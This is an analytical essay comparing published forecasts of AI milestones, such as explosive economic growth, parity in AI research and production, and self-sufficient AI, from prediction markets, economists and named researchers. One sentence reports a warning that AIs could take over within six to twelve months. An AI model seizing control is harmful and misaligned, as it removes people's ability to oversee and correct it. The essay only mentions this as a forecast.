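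It also conflicts with other answers on the same site. The 35 forecasters mentioned earlier expected growth of only 7.4 percent five years after AGI. On a Metaculus question about the highest growth in any year this century, the median of 52 forecasters was 11.3 percent by June 2026. In an older snapshot of that question, shown beside Barnett's (2020) *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030*, the upper quartile was 30.1 percent, which implies roughly a one in four chance of explosive growth by 2100. But if general AI has a 75 percent chance of arriving by October 2036, and explosive growth has a 58 percent chance of following within 15 years, the chance this century should be above 40 percent. Different people answered these questions and may have understood "human-level" and "general" AI differently, so individual forecasters may be consistent even though their combined answers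 don't give a single view.

The median Metaculus forecast for growth in 2030 rose from 3.8 percent in an earlier snapshot to 4.4 percent in June 2026, with an upper quartile of 6 percent. Most forecasters therefore expect growth in 2030 to be no more than about twice its usual rate, while it would have to reach 30 percent during the 2030s to count as explosive.

Manifold's prices deserve even less weight. At one point, about 19 traders on *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* gave explosive growth before 2027 a 3 percent chance, though growth would have had to accelerate almost at once. In July 2025, about 17 traders on *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years* gave tenfold growth by 2035 a 10 percent chance. That would take average growth of 26 percent a year over the decade, or 54 percent a year in the last five years if the first five averaged an ordinary 3 percent.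 Traders have little reason to correct such prices when doing so ties up play money for a decade. If the 25 percent for 2035 were off by a few points, it would still be above the floor, but a market with 44 traders and no real money could be wrong by much more.

Neither the economists nor the crowds give a reliable probability for 2036. The economists spent longer on their answers and explained them, but they forecast other years. The crowds forecast the relevant event, but their estimates are weakly supported and conflict with each other. Overall, the evidence seems to somewhat favour a probability below ten percent. A forecaster who expects AI and robots to replace nearly all human labour soon after AGI could still reasonably give a higher one.

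### What output can miss

AI could transform the world without causing growth anywhere near the 30 percent a year that counts as explosive. During the industrial revolution, world output grew by less than 1.4 percent a year. Explosive growth would resemble the industrial revolution in that the growth rate would again rise by a large multiple, but over years instead of generations.

Falling prices make rapid technological change hard to measure. Suppose people spend $98 on ordinary goods and $2 on AI services. The next year they buy ten times as many AI services at a tenth of the price, and everything else stays the same. Their spending is still $100. At the old prices, the AI services are now worth $20, so output has grown by 18 percent. At the new prices, the first year's AI services were worth only 20 cents, so output has grown from $98.20 to $100, or 1.8 percent. US statisticians combine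 the two methods by taking a geometric average, which gives 9.6 percent. The choice of method hardly matters when prices change slowly, but during an AI boom it could determine whether the milestone had been reached.

Even this assumes that statisticians notice the improvement. If a subscription costs the same but its AI gives far better medical or legal advice, they have to estimate how much more the service is worth. Economists in the survey pointed out that many uses of chatbots cost nothing extra, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could reduce the measured output of medicine. People might also use their gains to work less, and their extra free time would not count towards output. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55 percent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent today.

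Some respondents doubted that output would remain a useful measure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who forecast high growth asked whether activity in space would count towards US output, and whether the United States would still exist. Others thought AI might cause a catastrophe. One economist and one superforecaster thought there was at least a one in ten chance of a disaster that would wipe out all output, so they gave growth of minus 100 percent as their 10th percentile for 2050. In those futures, AI would have had an enormous impact without world output ever growing by 30 percent.

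## Forecasters who answer differently for different milestones

When different people forecast different milestones, the numbers may differ because of the milestones or because of the people. Comparing one person's forecasts of several milestones avoids this problem. Cotra and Greenblatt have both published such forecasts, and both give at least even odds that milestones requiring robots and factories as well as software will be reached by the mid-2030s. The sceptics Timothy B. Lee, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders have published probabilities only for very demanding milestones, and those probabilities are all below ten percent.

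### From research to mines and factories

Under Cotra's thresholds, a field reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, then parity when losing the AIs would hurt it more than losing its people, and finally supremacy when people only get in the way. No major industry has reached adequacy. Farmers would probably lose well over 90 percent of their harvest without machines, but the machines would produce nothing on their own. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a person helping a chess computer adds nothing to its play.

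On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies the three thresholds to two fields, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, power plants, and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. She expects these two fields to determine the pace of all the others.

When she wrote, she thought AI research was very close to adequacy. She thought the AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if people stopped doing any of the work, but she would not have been totally shocked to learn they could already make slow progress alone. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand over its research to AIs that could barely do it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years later. Parity would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expected supremacy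 within another year.

Redwood Research gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. The gap is short because she expects automated research to produce AIs that can learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, from far less data than current systems need. The main task after that would be to build enough robots and put AI to work in enough places. On this schedule, AI would reach supremacy in research by about early 2031, roughly a year and a half before it became more important than people in mines, chip factories and power plants.

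She gives much less weight to slow adoption, the economists' main reason for expecting ordinary growth. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. She argues that the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate. This argument is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power plants, where permits and construction can take years even if the owner wants to move quickly.

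In the same post, Cotra predicts that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. If a plague killed everyone in the first quarter of 2036, she writes, AI could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. To do that, AIs would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into chips, and find substitutes for materials that ran out. Karnofsky's twenty-year period ends just after that date, so Cotra gives a probability above 50 percent to a milestone that seems much harder to reach than his, in slightly less time. In 2022, she gave a 35 percent probability to transformative AI by 2036, although that milestone is much less demanding than self-sufficient AI.

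Her more recent forecasts may also be too cautious about software. In early 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer about 24 hours. About a month later, she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Faster progress in software would bring the research milestones forward, but it would have less effect on the time needed to build a chip factory.

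### Greenblatt's later dates

Greenblatt borrows Cotra's idea of parity. For AI research, he defines it as the point at which the leading company would be better off firing everyone who can program or has done machine learning research than going back to the AI of 2020. His median estimate for reaching that point is early 2031, about a year later than hers.

His physical milestone is broader than Cotra's because it covers winning wars as well as maintaining and improving the AI supply chain. The work includes mining, construction, biotechnology, military tactics and logistics. His median is late 2034, more than two years after her median for AI production. Including warfare may explain some of this difference. The rest suggests that they disagree more about how quickly AI can take over physical work than about how quickly it can take over research.

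Both medians fall before May 2036, so Greenblatt gives each milestone at least an even chance of arriving within Karnofsky's twenty-year window, provided governments don't adopt aggressive policies to slow AI.

Small changes in wording make little difference to his near-term forecast. He gives a 30 percent chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and about 26 percent for full automation, which he defines as a slowdown of only about 5 percent if the company fired everyone. If full automation implies parity, then about 87 percent of the futures with parity by that date also have full automation (26 divided by 30). Parity by 2028 would require very fast progress, and AI improving that quickly would probably reach full automation soon afterwards.

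Greenblatt's changes of mind have had a larger effect on his estimates. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave a 25 percent chance that AI able to largely automate AI research would exist within about four years, and 50 percent within eight, whether or not companies had fully deployed it. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved his probability that full automation would arrive in less than three years. At the start of 2026, he gave about a 15 percent chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and by March he had nearly doubled that estimate. He warns that his views are not very stable. In a comment on an AI Futures Project forecast, he gave early 2031 as his median for full automation, then wrote that on closer examination he expected it slightly later.

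The upward revision in 2026 came largely from software projects whose results are easy to check. Greenblatt had AI agents work almost unaided on two projects that might each take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. AI does well on such projects because it can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes them. On a difficult AI research task, which was also easy to check, the agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. This helps explain why his median for research parity was still almost five years away.

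Two of his milestones could arrive in either order. Parity in the supply chain and warfare requires a great many robots, but the AI that runs them could have abilities well within the human range. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires much greater intellectual ability but no robots. In the discussion of the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt said that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would probably come first if progress was fast, because there would be little time to build robots. With slower progress, parity could come first. His medians for the two are similar, but a reader pointed out that he considers Top-Expert-Dominating AI more likely than parity by early dates and less likely by later ones.

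Greenblatt made these forecasts in February and March 2026, before METR's November assessment of Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz says many people reconsidered their timelines in response to that assessment. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind and gave separate dates for two milestones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) estimated that AI matching the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, or possibly only a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Like Cotra, he expected a short gap between the milestones because automated research would fit a lot of progress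 into a single year.

### Whether robots need better minds or better bodies

Even people who agree on the milestone can give very different probabilities. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra considers it more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and so less than 10 percent by 2036. His median is fifty years away, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

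Lee bases his view partly on his reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He doubts they needed any major technical breakthrough, and suspects that reliability problems, maintenance costs and low profit margins slowed progress. He says Waymo's self-driving cars now basically work, but the company will still need years to build enough of them and get regulatory approval.

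Lee thinks humanoid robots have further to go. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right amount of force, which is difficult for robots. A human body can also work for decades, but a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Once someone has built a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

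Cotra replies that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and suspects they are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful and encourage companies to build many more. She also points out that Lee wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years.

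The number of robots a milestone requires greatly affects how soon it could be reached. Suppose factories make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double production every year. The total after n years is 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1), or about 10 million after ten years. It reaches 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. On these assumptions, the millions of robots Cotra speaks of would be possible within ten years, but the numbers Lee mentions would not. Lee also doubts that this growth has begun, because he thinks current robots are too fragile and clumsy to count. If most robots wore out within weeks, the total number made would far exceed the number at work.

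Lee expects factories to use cheap, specialised robots for 95 to 99 percent of the work and people for the rest. Those people would be spread around the world, because someone has to be on site to work a mine in Chile or climb a pole to fix a cable. He thinks an AI-run society would still need far more than a few thousand people, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, but she thinks the number could fall to thousands. Automating 99 percent of physical work would transform the economy without making AI self-sufficient, so Lee could consistently give self-sufficiency a low probability and transformative AI a much higher one.

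Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will have a financial incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AI will be able to work out unfamiliar tasks by reading and experimenting. Lee questions the incentive because, if workers aren't what limits production, replacing them would mainly save their wages. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, can supply, so automation would be valuable if it helped build and run more factories.

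Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might instead design tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves, which would make large numbers of robots unnecessary. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but that developing it might take decades.

Lee's examples are good evidence that robots spread slowly when profits are low and the AI is mediocre, but weaker evidence about a rich industry with much better AI. Still, Cotra's forecast requires success in mining, energy, transport and chipmaking at about the same time, and one missing supplier could stop the rest. Ten years therefore looks short unless AI becomes much better at learning physical work, which she expects.

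Both would change their forecasts in response to progress in humanoid robots. Cotra wants to see robots with better hands, more robots being made, and a detailed count of the people the AI supply chain still depends on. Lee would also watch cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take this as a sign that people would remain essential.

Lee gives no probability in the debate for any milestone confined to software. His phrase "wouldn't be surprised" suggests that he takes the chance seriously, but it could mean 10 percent or 40 percent. He agrees that a weaker milestone, a society run by AI in which people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people. But his median for self-sufficiency is fifty years away, so even the weaker milestone could come long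 after 2036.

### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give a much lower probability than Lee's upper limit. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI, roughly, as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent.

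Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted the definition strictly by requiring AI to be in use on a large scale by 2043, although the contest's wording covers only what AI can be trained to do. They were more lenient about cost, allowing up to $25 an hour, which was more than about 90 percent of the world's workers earned.

They then listed ten things that must happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The last column of the table shows the probabilities multiplied together.

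| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Computing costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
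| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The cost of computing lowers the overall probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain and would improve at most about a hundredfold. AGI would therefore have to use about a thousand times less computation than the brain. They gave an 80 percent chance that it would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than the brain. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AGI needs at least a thousand times less is about 17 percent, close to their estimate of 16 percent.

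One objection is that the steps are not independent. If someone invented the algorithms for AGI, investors would pay for more chip factories, so success at one step makes success at another more likely. Suppose two steps each have a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25 percent, but if they always succeed or fail together, it is 50 percent. Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent can therefore give a result that is far too low.

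Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they have allowed for these links, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the world is on course for AGI, they expect factories and power plants to be built much faster, but they also expect greater risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, which lower their overall estimate. They do not assume that every disaster would prevent AGI by 2043. For example, they give a severe depression about a 10 percent chance over twenty years, and a 50 percent chance of delaying AGI past 2043 if it happens, which reduces their estimate by only 5 percent.

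Their reply is mathematically correct, because multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact joint probability however closely the steps are linked. The dispute is therefore about whether the individual probabilities are high enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI would greatly speed up progress in computer hardware, because energy efficiency is already close to limits set by semiconductor physics. Cotra expects automated research to make the later steps much easier. She also suggests self-replicating machines as an alternative route, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders largely rule out, assuming that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors made in expensive factories.

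Changing any one of the ten estimates would not raise the total to ten percent. If affordable computing were certain, the total would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. If no disaster or regulation could derail progress, it would be 1.1 percent, so the low total does not depend mainly on slowdowns that other forecasters leave out. Someone who was certain of the first three steps and accepted the other seven estimates would get a 10.4 percent probability by 2043. The probability by 2036 would be lower, because there would be seven fewer years to build robots, chip factories and power plants.

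Some of their evidence about software is out of date. They supported their estimate for the algorithms partly by noting that companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars without making them reliable enough. Lee, also a sceptic, now says that Waymo's technology basically works. Software progress since 2023 makes 60 percent look too low for the algorithms, but it has not removed the need for robots, chips and electricity.

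Their reasons for doubt also differ from Lee's. They give cheap, good robots a 60 percent chance by 2043 if the earlier steps succeed, but computing costs lower their overall estimate far more. Lee thinks AI might have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but expects robots to take much longer. Evidence that computing had become cheap enough would therefore weaken their argument much more than Lee's.

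Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were much more optimistic about milestones with looser definitions. Their strict definition excludes AI that needs too much computing power to use widely, even if it is as intelligent as people, writes well-cited scientific papers and advises governments. It also excludes robots that can do most human labour but cost more than low-paid workers. They expected important steps towards AGI by 2043, possibly including AGI too expensive to meet their definition. They thought the strict milestone was "rather likely" by 2100. Sanders has added that they would have given higher probabilities to AI as smart as people, or to AI that raised world output by more than 100 percent, but he did not say how much higher.

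Their 0.4 percent estimate is therefore no evidence that they would reject Karnofsky's ten percent claim. AI too expensive to replace most workers could still develop a technology that transformed the economy, which would meet one of his conditions.

### Who is above ten percent, and for what

The table compares these forecasts with a ten percent chance by May 2036.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Probability by May 2036 |
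|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 | Above 10% |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 | Above 10% |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 | Above 10% |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Median early 2031 | Above 10% |
| Greenblatt | Parity in the AI supply chain and warfare | Median late 2034 | Above 10% |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 | Above 10% |
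| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Less than 10% within 20 years | Below 10% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less | 0.4% by 2043 | Below 10% |

None of these forecasters has given one milestone a probability above ten percent and another a probability below it. Lee comes closest, because he takes seriously the possibility that AI will have the cognitive abilities within ten years, but he has given a probability only for self-sufficiency. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues are a better documented case, but only as a group. They gave the rapid scenario for AI's capabilities a 14 percent probability, but gave US growth above 10 percent a year only about 1 percent.

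The lack of individual examples may be partly due to the questions people were asked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were responding to a contest with a demanding definition, and Lee was debating self-sufficient AI because Cotra had proposed it. If someone had also asked them about AI that could automate AI research, they might well have given probabilities above ten percent.

Someone could consistently accept Greenblatt's median for research parity and share Lee's doubts about robots, giving research parity at least a 50 percent chance by 2036 and self-sufficient AI less than 10 percent. If self-sufficiency requires research parity, they would have to believe that even if research parity arrives by 2036, the chance of self-sufficient AI by then is less than 20 percent. That is reasonable for anyone who expects useful humanoid robots to take another decade to build and distribute.
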